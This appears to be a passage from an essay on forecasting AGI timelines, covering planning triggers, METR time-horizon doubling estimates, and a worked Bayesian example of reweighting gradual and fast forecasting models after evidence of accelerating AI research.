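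Each plan should include triggers, observable events that force planners to reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI comes late. Planners can adjust support for workers as job losses appear, but they should base security measures on what AI can do. If AI could become transformative in the late 2020s, annual reviews would be too slow.

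A trigger works only if planners agree in advance how to measure it. Suppose they define a multi-week project as 80 hours of human work. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, so it would need one more doubling, which at 3.6 months per doubling would come around the start of 2027. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI at 16 minutes. Reaching 80 hours from there would take 8.2 doublings, or until mid-2029 even at four months each.

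Governments that plan with scenarios still need probabilities, because they can't prepare fully for everything and have to judge which scenarios deserve money. The choice between 9% and 25.5% can matter for that judgment, but many decisions don't depend on the exact number. Mowshowitz's test for plans in *Quickly, There's No Time* is useful whichever forecast is right. He considers a plan inadequate if it assumes either that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or, with no fallback, that the crucial events will happen that year.

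### When one method is surprised

A forecaster who pools methods also needs a way to adjust the forecast when an event contradicts one of them. If each weight is the probability that a model is right, the forecaster can update the weights by Bayes' rule, as with the first-trial probabilities for AI research.

Suppose a forecaster gives a gradual model 80% of the weight and a fast model 20%. The gradual model gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and the fast one gives it 70%, so the pooled forecast is 30%. AI research then speeds up by an amount to which the gradual model had given a 4% chance and the fast model a 30% chance:

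| Model | Old weight | Old weight × chance of the speed-up | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 80% | 3.2% | 35% |
| Fast | 20% | 6.0% | 65% |

The pooled chance of AGI by 2030 rises to 53% even if neither model's forecast changes. This assumes that the speed-up is real and that one of the two models is right. If both models had given the speed-up less than a 5% chance, the forecaster should suspect that both are wrong. Cotra allowed for that possibility by putting 10% weight on "more than any anchor predicts."

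If a forecaster can find the faulty part of a model, correcting that part is more precise than reweighting the whole model. The largest error in Cotra's model was its rate of algorithmic progress, and replacing that number kept the rest of the model useful. Any other model that used the same rate would need the same correction, even if its predictions had held up so far.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that the new model had erred in the opposite direction, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly say why. After two large errors in opposite directions, it seems wiser to widen the range of dates than only to shift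 the median.

How far a forecaster should move also depends on what they had already taken into account. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor changes after METR's report because he had already believed much of what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace. He thinks people who made major changes had been too slow to update before. Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel were among those who gave new views on timelines after the report. A forecaster who has already adjusted for the report shouldn't move again just because others did, unless those others offer evidence or arguments beyond the report.
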